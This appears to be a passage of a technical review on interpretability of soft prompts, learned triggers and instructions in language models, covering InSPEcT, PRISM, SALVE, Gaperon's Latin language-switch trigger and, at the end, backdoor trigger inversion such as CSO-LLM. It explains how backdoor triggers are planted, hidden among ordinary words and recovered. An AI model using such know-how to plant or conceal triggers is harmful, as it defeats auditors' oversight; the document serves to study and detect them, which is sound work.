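Velmurugan also cites work showing that fine-tuning can pass on a preference without this kind of entanglement, so entanglement is at most a partial explanation of subliminal learning. It is still a reason for caution when reading back a learned token, because a word could do well in plug-in evaluation through a chance entanglement, even if it doesn't mean what the token means.

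### Training a translator for soft prompts

Asking a model about a token works only if the model can discuss the token as a word. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) presents InSPEcT, a method that avoids this requirement. InSPEcT first runs the model on a soft prompt and saves the activations at one layer. It then gives the same model a list of task descriptions, each with its possible answers, ending in a row of placeholders. It replaces the activations at the placeholders with the saved ones and lets the model continue the list.

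For a soft prompt trained on film reviews, the model might write "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The best descriptions named all the possible answers. In general, descriptions got better as the soft prompt's accuracy rose, and longer soft prompts gave better descriptions.

InSPEcT can sometimes reveal how a soft prompt solves a task. Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in SNLI tend to appear with particular answers, so models can use them as shortcuts. When the researchers asked which features the prompts relied on, the descriptions contained more of these words than before training. Soft prompts whose descriptions included the words also tended to over-predict the associated answers, while the others showed no such bias on average. This is a correlation, but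 it links the descriptions to a bias that the task itself doesn't require.

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a translator that takes a soft prompt of 20 vectors and describes its meaning in words. The translator is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with a small LoRA adapter. To get many soft prompts with known meanings for training, they generated 5,500 small classification tasks, each with five related labels such as music, films, books, art and software, and trained a soft prompt for each task. For a second, more general translator, they used 539 language tasks with written instructions and made ten paraphrases of each instruction.

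On new classification tasks, the first translator named 80 percent of the correct labels. It sometimes named all five even for soft prompts that performed poorly on their own task. From a prompt with 41 percent accuracy, for example, it produced all five correct labels, "compassion, sorrow, mercy, pity, empathy". Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that such prompts may specify the task correctly but that the model can't carry it out. The translator may instead have recovered one or two labels from the vectors and guessed the rest, since the labels in every training task were closely related.

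The researchers tested the general translator on 96 new tasks by using its descriptions as prompts. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answers. The soft prompts averaged about 0.70 and the descriptions averaged 0.22, or about 32 percent of the soft prompts' score. Descriptions from InSPEcT reached 13 percent. The translator's 0.22 average uses the best of ten descriptions for each task, chosen using the training examples. With one description per task, the average was 0.18.

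The 32 percent understates the translator's quality, because even a perfect description would have scored low. The original instructions averaged only 0.236 on the training tasks. Soft prompts probably score so much higher because their training also teaches the exact form of the answers, which a description rarely conveys.

InSPEcT was also at a disadvantage. Its results depend heavily on which layers the activations are taken from and inserted into, and this model has 1,024 possible combinations. The researchers chose one combination for all the new tasks, using only 50 training tasks. On the news, film-review and subjectivity tasks from its own evaluation, InSPEcT found all the labels, as the translator did.

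The translator's mistakes can be hard to spot because they are fluent. Given a soft prompt for rating film reviews on a five-point scale, the general translator described a task of sorting sentences into invitations, calls to retweet and other information. The instructions it was trained on describe tasks but not how to solve them, so it was not trained to mention shortcuts like those InSPEcT found.

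A useful description may draw little from the learned vectors. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the object-finding study discussed earlier, researchers had the vision-language model describe the images with a trained soft prompt active, then summarised the descriptions into a written prompt. This prompt scored 12.5 for finding objects, compared with 12.2 when the researchers repeated the procedure without the soft prompt. The soft prompt therefore added 0.3 points on average, though it added 4.1 for aerial images, which the model handles poorly.

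### Reading instructions from activations

An alias that works like its written instruction might leave similar traces in the model's activations while the model writes a response. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trained a reader to list the instructions behind a response from such traces. The reader was tested on written prompts, not learned aliases, though it might work on those too.

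PRISM takes the residual stream at layer 16 of Qwen3.5-9B for the last 128 tokens of a response. A learned mapping turns these activations into input vectors, which serve as a soft prompt for a copy of the same model with a LoRA adapter. The copy then writes a list of instructions. Training began with about 280,000 prompts whose instructions the researchers had a model extract. Reinforcement learning followed, with a judge model comparing each list with the extracted one. The reward was

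$$r = \text{coverage} - 0.4 \cdot \text{hallucination} - \text{length penalty}$$

Coverage is the share of the real instructions that appear in PRISM's list, and hallucination is the share of its items that have no support. The length penalty applies when the list has less than half or more than 1.5 times the correct number of items. Suppose a prompt contains five instructions and PRISM lists four, of which three are right and one is invented. Coverage is 0.6, hallucination is 0.25, and the reward is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

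The test had four parts: simple requests, prompts with several constraints on style and format, prompts that gave the model a covert goal, and documents with instructions planted in them. The table gives coverage in percent. Activation Oracles was the best of the other methods that read activations. GPT-5.5 was given only the text of the response.

| Reader | Simple requests | Constraints | Covert goals | Planted instructions | Average |
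|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 97.7 | 76.1 | 64.6 | 68.5 | 76.7 |
| PRISM, attention to the prompt blocked | 93.0 | 48.1 | 32.8 | 41.2 | 53.8 |
| PRISM, user's prompt removed | 83.4 | 32.2 | 22.7 | 38.7 | 44.3 |
| Activation Oracles | 89.8 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.5, response text only | 91.9 | 44.4 | 46.1 | 53.6 | 59.0 |

PRISM covered far more instructions than the other readers, and only 2.0 percent of its items were hallucinations. But GPT-5.5 found more instructions from the text alone than Activation Oracles did from the activations, although it was heavily penalized for its long lists. For simple requests, a reader hardly needs activations, because the request can be inferred from the response.

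The rows with restricted access to the prompt use the same responses as the first row. Blocking the response tokens' attention to the prompt cut PRISM's coverage to 53.8 percent. A good part of its advantage therefore comes from prompt information that enters the activations while the model processes the response but isn't in the response's words. Gressel and colleagues caution that both restrictions create conditions absent from PRISM's training, so the figures don't cleanly separate the contribution of this information from that of the words.

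The main limitation is that the labels record what the prompt asked for, not what the model did. On two collections of harmful or deceptive requests that Qwen almost always refused or failed to carry out, PRISM still recovered 61.5 and 87.1 percent of the relevant instructions. An item in PRISM's list shows that an instruction was present, but the model may have ignored or rejected it.

### Recovering the instruction behind a dataset

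When only a model's outputs are available, it may still be possible to work back to the prompt that produced them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, applied this idea to the number lists from subliminal learning. Let *s\** be the hidden prompt, *x* a query and *y* a response that the model wrote with *s\** in place. For any other prompt *s*, the average loss on the data is

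$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

The first term, the entropy *H*, measures how unpredictable the responses are and does not depend on *s*. The second is the same kind of divergence as in the definition of an alias. It is zero for the hidden prompt and, under mild assumptions, positive for every other prompt. With unlimited data and a perfect search, the prompt that best predicts the responses would therefore be the hidden one.

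Searching every possible text is impossible, so Hu and colleagues use a method called SALVE. It first trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors on the data. It then puts the soft prompt in the system prompt's place and asks the model to repeat its system prompt. Because the replies are unreliable, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of twelve rounds, it takes the four best texts so far, samples sixteen next sentences for each, and keeps the four extended texts that best predict 256 training examples.

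Qwen2.5-7B generated the data under a prompt to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times for each animal, and 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. One of the prompts recovered for cats began by describing "a highly enthusiastic and knowledgeable assistant with a profound love for cats". With the recovered prompts, the model named the animal as its favourite 88 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent with the true prompts and 4 percent with no prompt.

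Seven other methods searched for words without asking the model to describe a soft prompt, and none found a text that named the animal. One of them, GBDA, produced gibberish that predicted the number lists fairly well, with a loss of 0.452, compared with 0.437 for SALVE, 0.410 for the true prompt and 0.523 for no prompt. With this gibberish in place, however, the model named the animal only 9 percent of the time. A text can thus reproduce a prompt's effect on one kind of query but not on another, which is a good reason to run plug-in evaluation on queries unlike those used to find the description.

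These results also qualify the trade-off between fluency and fit that Patel and colleagues reported. Some of the other methods did fit the data less well when they had to produce fluent text, but SALVE's prompts were fluent and still had the lowest loss of any recovered prompts. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on the search method. Sampling many complete descriptions and keeping the best also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, so the sentence-by-sentence search was not essential here.

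SALVE was much less reliable when the first model's preference came from a steering vector rather than a prompt. In about a third of those runs, one of the candidate texts named the animal, but SALVE selected another that predicted the data better. A written prompt may not be able to reproduce the effect of a steering vector, so the text that fits the data best may not mention the preference.

The recovered prompts can also include invented details. SALVE was also tested on real preference data that had been filtered, using other researchers' selection method, to make models agree with users too readily. One recovered prompt contained a promise to give only compliments, which fits that goal, but also described the assistant as "very judgmental about carbs". An auditor who didn't already know the goal could not easily tell which part to believe.

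### What can be read and what controls the answer

To show that a description matches what the model computes, researchers would have to change the internal state it describes and see the behaviour change to match. Velmurugan's experiments with favourite numbers show why reading the state is not enough. They separately measured how well the model's upcoming answer could be read from its activations and how much those activations controlled the answer.

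To measure control, Velmurugan used activation patching, copying the activation at the last position from a prompt with one favourite number (the donor) into a prompt with another (the recipient). Comparing many pairs of prompts gave the equation

$$z(\text{patched}) = \alpha + \beta\, z(\text{donor}) + \gamma\, z(\text{recipient})$$

where *z* is an animal's score relative to the other animals. If β is near 1 and γ near 0, the copied activation determines the answer. Halfway through the network, β was 0.038 in the smaller Llama model and 0.773 in the larger one.

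Velmurugan measured what could be read after each layer by applying the model's final output step to the activations there. In both models, this method reached half its final accuracy only about 72 to 74 percent of the way through the layers. So in the larger model, the activation had considerable control over the answer well before this method could read the answer clearly. A better method might have found the answer sooner, but a method's accuracy at a given layer still doesn't measure how much that layer matters.

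Ramati and colleagues suggest, but did not carry out, a comparable test for descriptions of soft prompts. A researcher would edit the description, convert the edited version back into vectors and check whether the model's performance changes accordingly. For the one-sentence token, one could change "one sentence" to "two sentences" in the description and see whether the new vector produces two-sentence answers.

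## Where in the network does the binding sit, and does it share machinery with the plain instruction?

A new token's binding is in its embedding, and an ordinary phrase's binding is somewhere in the weights. It is harder to find out what happens between the input and the answer, and whether a written instruction would have the same effect through the same parts of the network.

The most closely studied example is a Latin phrase that makes a model switch from English to French. Near the output, the phrase and ordinary French text seem to use much of the same machinery. In the middle layers, the phrase may produce its own signal, but the evidence for this is weaker. Most of the comparisons are with French text rather than a written request for French, so part of the answer has to come from research on ordinary instructions.

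### A Latin phrase for "continue in French"

Researchers at the French institute Inria developed Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Some of its pretraining texts switch from English to French mid-sentence, right after a three-word Latin phrase, and others switch to German after a different Latin phrase. When a new English prompt ends with one of these phrases, the model continues in the corresponding language up to 99 percent of the time. The behaviour is harmless, and software can measure it automatically.

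Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for where in the network the models recognise a phrase. They took 1,000 English passages and added either a real phrase or one of ten fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word. They copied activations from runs with the real phrase into runs with a fake one. The signal formed at the phrase's last token, between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the layers.

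In the 24-billion-parameter model, recognition took only the first four to seven layers, so deeper networks may not need more layers for it. The German phrase in the smallest model was an exception. Its signal first appeared at an earlier token and reached the last token only around layer 12 of 16, well outside the reported range.

### Three to six heads in common

The same researchers compared the attention heads that respond to a phrase with those that respond to ordinary text in the target language. To find the trigger heads, they took a run with a fake phrase, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real phrase, and measured the change in the log-probability of the first token *y* of the translated continuation:

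$$\Delta_{\text{head}} = \log p(y \mid \tilde{x},\; a_{\text{head}} \leftarrow \bar{a}_{\text{head}}) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the prompt with the fake phrase, $a_{\text{head}}$ is the head's output and $\bar{a}_{\text{head}}$ is the average that replaces it. They found the language heads without using Latin, by comparing prompts in the target language with English prompts, both followed by a continuation in the target language.

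They took the ten highest-scoring heads from each experiment and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number of different heads on the two lists combined. With *x* heads in common,

$$J = \frac{x}{20 - x}$$

Two lists of ten heads that share five have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. Across the three models and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. The 8-billion-parameter model had five shared heads for French and six for German. It has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

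However, random lists are an easy baseline to beat. Both experiments score a head by how much it raises the probability of a word in the target language, so a head that promotes French words near the output will tend to score well in both, whatever activated it. The most prominent shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30, close to the last layer, 31. The overlap is therefore good evidence of a shared output stage but provides little evidence about earlier layers.

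A common head does not necessarily do the same thing in both cases. For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the top common head's average outputs under the phrase and under French text had a cosine similarity of 0.37. Across the other models and languages, the similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80.

Lasnier and colleagues also switched off the common heads to test whether the models needed them. For German, this made the models worse at predicting the correct continuation than switching off random heads did, both after the phrase and after German text. For French, it had a noticeable effect only in the smallest of the three models. The researchers suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave the larger models other ways to produce French, which could make up for the missing heads. In the larger models, the common heads can push the output towards French, but there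 is no evidence that the switch to French depends on them.

### From nine tokens to a French word

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French phrase through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. They measured the logit difference *LD*, which is the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens, at the position where the model predicts the next token. They replaced the phrase's embeddings with noise, restored one activation at a time, and calculated how much of the difference came back:

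$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100$$

The median difference was about 5.5 with the phrase and −0.9 with noise, so an activation that raises it from −0.9 to 3.1 recovers about 62 percent of the gap.

The researchers describe three stages. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the phrase's nine tokens into the last position. Many heads contribute, and none recovers more than about 3 percent alone. In layers 8 to 30, the signal stays at the last position, and no feed-forward part (MLP) in those layers adds to it. The last layer's MLP then converts the signal into higher scores for French words. Restoring that MLP alone recovers about 62 percent. Attention in layer 17 recovers 22 percent on average, but the figure varies so much between prompts that the role of that layer's attention is unclear.

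The boundaries of the first stage depend partly on the method. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1 percent when noise replaced the phrase, but 47 percent when random common English words did. The researchers think noise damages the other positions so badly that later heads can't get usable information from them. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

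They also tested whether the phrase must appear exactly as it did in training. In the table, A, B and C stand for the phrase's three words, each made of three tokens.

| Word order | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

Mixing up all nine tokens did much more damage, with French tokens scoring higher than English ones in 12 percent of prompts, compared with 98 percent for the intact phrase. So each word has to stay whole, but word order matters little.

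Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word and then add the results, which would give the same sum in any order. The drop for the full reversal, C B A, doesn't quite fit this account. Each word position and each pair of neighbours in C B A also occurs in an order that works well, so the drop must come from their combination. Even so, the binding is looser than an exact match with a stored string.

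### Is the signal in the middle layers separate from French?

The claim that the signal takes a detour comes from probes that Kulumba and colleagues trained at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes classified real French correctly at every layer. But when an English prompt ended with the Latin phrase, the probability they assigned to French was near zero through much of the middle and late layers, then close to one at the last layer.

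The last position nevertheless carried the signal at every layer. When the researchers replaced its activation at any layer with the one from a corrupted run, the switch to French largely disappeared, with about 95 percent of the effect removed when the corruption used English words. This is almost unavoidable near the end of the network, since the model predicts the next token from this position. The result is more informative for the middle layers, because later attention heads could have read the phrase again from its other tokens but evidently did not do so enough to restore the switch.

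Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal (perpendicular) to the natural direction for French, but they found no stable French direction in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is supposed to be hidden. To look for the direction, they subtracted the activation for each of 30 English sentences from that for its French translation and averaged the differences. The differences pointed in similar directions only in layers 0 to 5. The researchers acknowledge this and rely mainly on their patching experiments, which show that the signal matters but not that it is orthogonal to French.

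The probe readings may also have a simpler explanation. The probes learned to recognise text already in French, but the test prompts contained only English and Latin. An "English" reading may therefore correctly describe the text so far without indicating the language of the next word. A fairer probe would be trained on English prompts that differ only in whether they request an answer in French or English.

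### Different signals, the same output

The two Gaperon studies are compatible, even though one describes triggers as hijacking existing language circuits and the other describes a detour. Two inputs can use the same output machinery without having the same representation on the way there. Take an invented neuron in the last feed-forward part that promotes French words whenever its activity *n* is positive:

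$$n = \max(0,\; w \cdot h), \qquad w = e_1 + e_2$$

Here *h* is the incoming activation, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If French text produces $h = e_1$ and the Latin phrase produces $h = e_2$, the neuron's activity is 1 in both cases. A probe that measures only the component along $e_1$ would detect the French text but not the phrase.

A third study tried to separate the parts of this process. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate an activation *x* as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set:

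$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature. Its strength $h_j$ is usually zero, and *b* is a constant vector. The researchers looked for features that were active at the end of a Latin phrase but not in ordinary text or in plain requests such as "Translate from English to French". They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 when the feature detects the phrase with no misses or false alarms.

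They then tested whether these features controlled the behaviour. In one test, they added a feature to 100 prompts without the phrase and counted how many continuations changed language. In the other, they removed the selected features from prompts with the phrase and measured how much the rate of switching fell. The table gives the best results from several autoencoders at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model.

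| Source of features | Best F1 | French induced | Fall in French | German induced | Fall in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 1 point |
| Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

All three places contained features that recognised the phrases almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream gave much control over the output. Removing features could block the switch to German, but adding one never caused it. The researchers attribute this to German making up less than 1 percent of the training data. At layer 31, the best French features mostly promoted common French words, and neither adding nor removing them had a useful effect. They seem to reflect a choice the model has already made.

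The 89 percent comes from only one of four residual-stream autoencoders. Another induced French in 4 percent of prompts, and the other two approximated the activations too poorly to preserve the switch. In the successful autoencoder, the feature that best detected the French phrase also best detected the German one, so it seems to register that one of the phrases is present, not which language should follow.

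These results give some support for a separate signal in the middle layers, because the best detectors are almost inactive on translation requests. But the tests of control used up to ten candidate features for each autoencoder, some with an F1 as low as 0.05, so the feature that induced French may also be active when a user simply asks for a translation.

In autoencoders trained on text without the Latin phrases, Antoun and colleagues found layer 15 features that caused the model to respond in French on 91 percent of ordinary prompts and in German on 93 percent. But when these autoencoders' approximations replaced the model's activations on prompts with a phrase, the rate of switching fell to 16 percent for French and zero for German. The autoencoders thus lost the phrase's signal, as we would expect if it is made of different parts from the features that control language on ordinary prompts.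 However, an autoencoder may lose any rare signal it has not learned, and two of those trained with the phrases lost this one too.

### Instructions and examples use partly different heads

Even two ordinary ways of giving a model the same task can rely on different attention heads. The evidence comes from function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. Suppose a prompt lists "Japan: Tokyo" and "Chile: Santiago" and ends with "Egypt:". Researchers record each head's output at the last token and average it over many such prompts. They then use prompts with shuffled answers and substitute one head's average output at a time, to see how much this raises the probability of the correct answer. The function vector for task *t* is the sum of the averages for the most effective heads, *H*:

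$$v_t = \sum_{a \in H} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model name a capital without any examples in the prompt.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method to written instructions for 50 simple tasks, such as "Map a country to its capital city". Their baseline prompts contained irrelevant text or instructions for other tasks instead of shuffled answers. Adding an instruction's function vector raised the best models' accuracy on bare queries from below 20 percent to above 50 percent.

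They selected the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples. The two lists shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B (Jaccard indices of 0.21 and 0.11). In Gaperon, the lists for the Latin phrases and for ordinary foreign text overlapped about as much or more, with indices of 0.18 to 0.43. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and list lengths differ, but it suggests that partial overlap is not a sign that a trigger works in an unusual way.

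The two sets of heads are not interchangeable either. Function vectors generally lost less accuracy when the researchers combined heads found with instructions and activations from examples than when they did the reverse. The top heads for instructions also had smaller individual effects, so a model seems to spread an instruction over more heads than a task shown by examples. Adding both vectors usually helped, but adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models, so some of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector.

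Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap by selecting heads differently. They identified the vocabulary tokens that each head's output promotes most strongly, then looked for heads whose tokens included words that name the task. For a request to find an antonym, for example, certain heads promote "opposite" and "reverse". Across 17 tasks, instructions and examples shared an average of 73 percent of these heads.

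Patching suggested that the heads also do the same job in both cases. Copying average activations from either kind of prompt into a bare query improved accuracy by similar amounts, while copying activations from a related but different task did not. But the criterion for choosing heads was loose. A head qualified if one of its top ten tokens named the task in at least 10 percent of prompts. These heads accounted for anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent of task performance.

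Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues chose them by the words they promote, so both findings can be right. A model may have a common internal label for a task while its most influential heads depend on how the prompt presents it. It would be useful to check whether a learned token that stands for "give the opposite" makes the heads Yang and colleagues chose promote the word "opposite". In their study, those heads were less active when a prompt led to a wrong answer, which could help explain why an alias works less well than its instruction.

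### When does a model take in an ordinary instruction?

Like the Latin phrase, an ordinary instruction seems to have much of its effect early. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) studied this in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, using short, simple tasks and three Llama models. In one prompt, the model was given the lines "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and told to return the value of one field. The researchers took a prompt for the "glyph" value and, at a chosen layer, replaced that keyword's activations with those for "fruit".

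In the early layers, this often changes the answer from "sigma" to "orange". After a certain layer, which the researchers call the onset, it rarely does. The onset came at about the same depth for two-step tasks, although it varied somewhat between models and tasks.

They interpret the onset as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. The experiment directly supports only the narrower conclusion that later layers no longer need the keyword because other positions have already copied the relevant information. In two of the three basic tasks, the keyword selects an item in the prompt rather than an operation. The third task is closer to an instruction, since the keyword selects either the first or the last letter of a word.

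In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) used instructions that come before the query, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." They copied the residual stream at the instruction's final punctuation mark into a run with a filler token instead of an instruction. This raised the correct answer's rank among the model's possible next tokens. The OLMo-2 models they tested must therefore form a summary of the instruction before they reach the adjective.

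One instruction had two sentences: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." The full stop after the first sentence had the largest number of strong paths to the answer. The model apparently forms a usable summary as soon as the main request is complete.

Copying two layers together often worked better than the separate effects would suggest. If *f* is the improvement from copying a set of layers, then

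$$f(\{i, j\}) > f(\{i\}) + f(\{j\})$$

This is a problem for methods that test one component at a time, because a component that works only together with others gets a low score. Kulumba and colleagues measured small effects for individual heads, and Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads individually for their top-ten lists. Both methods could miss heads that matter only in combination.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced the strongest attention paths in the smallest OLMo models and found that different instructions activated nearly the same heads in the first layers but different heads later. They conclude that the summary determines which later circuit handles the query, and that instruction tuning gives it this role. If so, an alias could be processed differently from its instruction in the early layers and still have the same effect, provided it produced an equivalent summary.

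All these experiments trace signals through a finished model, but they do not identify which weights training changed to create them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, address this by comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version of it. They copy the weights of one component *c*, such as an attention head, into the base model and measure how much of an internal signal for following the instruction returns:

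$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with tuned } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

This score is an average over many prompts. *F* is the similarity between the model's activation at a chosen layer and a vector that represents the instruction. A score of 0.2 means one component's weights restore a fifth of the difference.

The signal for ordinary instruction following probably originates in the shallow layers. Attention heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and later parts of the network turn it into a response. This order resembles the one in Gaperon. The same method could help locate the binding of a fine-tuned phrase, because researchers can compare the fine-tuned model with the original. For a phrase learned in pretraining, they would need a matching model trained without that phrase.

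### From French to richer instructions

A language switch is useful because it lets researchers separate recognising the phrase, carrying its signal and choosing the output. Antoun and colleagues expect this division to apply to other triggers, even if the layers and components differ. But a switch to French is unusually easy to sustain, because once a model has written a few words of French, those words make more French likely. The patching experiments in the two earlier Gaperon studies measured only the first token after the phrase, whereas an instruction such as "answer in one sentence" has to take effect many tokens later.

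The change needed to switch the output language to French also depends little on the query. A general push towards French words works for both a question about tides and a recipe. An instruction not to give medical advice has to change nothing for most questions and a great deal for a few, so a constant steering vector suits the language switch better than the medical instruction.

Different kinds of instruction do seem to affect different amounts of the network. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared activations with and without system prompts in 17 models. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged:

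$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top} X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top} X\|_F\, \|Y^{\top} Y\|_F}$$

The matrices *X* and *Y* contain the token vectors at one layer under the two conditions, after subtraction of their averages, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the arrangements match. The researchers counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95. These are their averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters:

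| Type of system prompt | Layers changed |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety rules | 7.3% |
| Minimal instruction | 4.9% |

A probe could still identify the type of prompt at every layer, averaging 97.8 percent accuracy, compared with 21 percent for guessing. So a layer can contain information about an instruction even when the overall arrangement of its activations hardly changes.

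System prompts changed 3.6 percent of the layers in a small Qwen model but 68.8 percent in OLMo-2-7B. In 16 of the 17 models, restoring the most changed layers to their state without the prompt altered the output more than restoring the least changed ones. This supports using CKA to identify which layers matter, though the test used only ten coding questions per model.

Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety prompts without deeply acting on them. But their 100 test queries covered general topics such as factual recall, reasoning and creative writing. Safety rules would apply to few of these queries, so the prompts' effect could look shallow even if models follow the rules when they apply. Safety prompts and the instruction "You have no restrictions" changed the same layers by nearly equal amounts, with an average correlation of 0.997. This does not show that the two instructions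 work in the same way, because they could change those layers in different directions, and neither would probably change the answers to most of these queries much.

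## Can an unknown trigger be recovered from the model?

Researchers have recovered unknown triggers from small models, mostly when the trigger was a short, fixed phrase and they knew what behaviour to look for. They have had much less success with large models and realistic triggers. Searches often return an input that produces the behaviour but isn't the one used in training, which makes the results hard to interpret.

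Most of this research is about backdoors, which are triggers that someone has hidden in a model together with the behaviour they switch on. The same problem arises with any learned alias that nobody has recorded. Researchers have the model, and may also know the behaviour, but must find the input, whereas in the read-back experiments described earlier they had the input and wanted to know what it meant.

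### Searching for the right tokens

Trigger inversion treats this as an optimisation problem:

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x \oplus z)}\big[B(y)\big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *z* is a candidate trigger, $x \oplus z$ is the two joined together, and *B*(*y*) is 1 if the response *y* shows the suspected behaviour and 0 otherwise. For example, if we suspect that a hidden phrase makes a model answer in one sentence, *B*(*y*) is 1 for one-sentence answers, and we search for the *z* that produces them for the most questions. But the plain request "answer in one sentence" would score as well as any hidden phrase, so even a perfect search could return an input that nobody planted.

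The number of possible triggers is also very large. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows over 3 quadrillion triggers of three tokens, and a computer testing a million per second would need about a century to try them all. Gradient descent can't search for tokens directly because it moves in small steps and tokens are discrete. Some methods therefore use gradients only to shortlist replacements for a token, then test each one. Others build up the trigger one token at a time.

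A third option is to let *z* be a series of free vectors, as in a soft prompt. Gradient descent then works normally, and the search is much faster. But the real words nearest to the resulting vectors can be misleading, as Khashabi and colleagues showed, so this search may reveal that a trigger exists without revealing what it is.

Early attempts to recover triggers did poorly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recounts that gradient-based methods in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, reached a recall of only about 0.16, comparable to that of randomly sampling sentences.

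One reason for such failures is that ordinary words can hide the trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, trained a small model to classify film reviews and to call any review positive if the phrase "Tell me seriously" followed it. The phrase worked every time. They then scored about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards "positive". The top tokens included "Effective" and "adept", while "seriously" came 830th. In a model without the trigger, "loves" and "masterpiece" scored just as high. These words affect the answer because of their ordinary meaning.

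Banning positive words doesn't solve the problem, because the model also gave "seriously" on its own a probability of at least 0.98 of being positive. Li and colleagues instead penalise candidates that work in the way a positive review would. They minimise

$$J(z) = M(z) + \lambda\, C(z), \qquad C(z) = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\Big[\cos\big(\phi(x \oplus z) - \phi(x),\; \phi(x') - \phi(x)\big)\Big]$$

*M*(*z*) is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the suspected target label, so it is low when *z* works. The vector φ is the last token's activation in a chosen layer, *x* is a negative review and *x′* is a positive one. *C* is high if adding *z* moves the activation towards those of real positive reviews. With λ at 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327, or about 16.6, and falls from first place to 2,354th. "Seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100, or about 5.8, and rises to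 second.

The table adds up their results for Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned to sort questions into seven topics. They trained 40 models with a trigger (20 with "Tell me seriously" and 20 with the nonsense token "mb") and 10 without one. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target topic. UAT and GBDA search for inputs but do not decide whether a model has a trigger.

| Method | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" found | "mb" found | Models detected | False alarms |
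|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, real tokens | 55 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
| CSO, free vectors | – | – | 35 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| Token search without the penalty | 13 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| DBS | 1 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 15 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | 3 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| UAT | 8 of 60 | 12 of 20 | – | – |
| GBDA | 0 of 60 | none | – | – |

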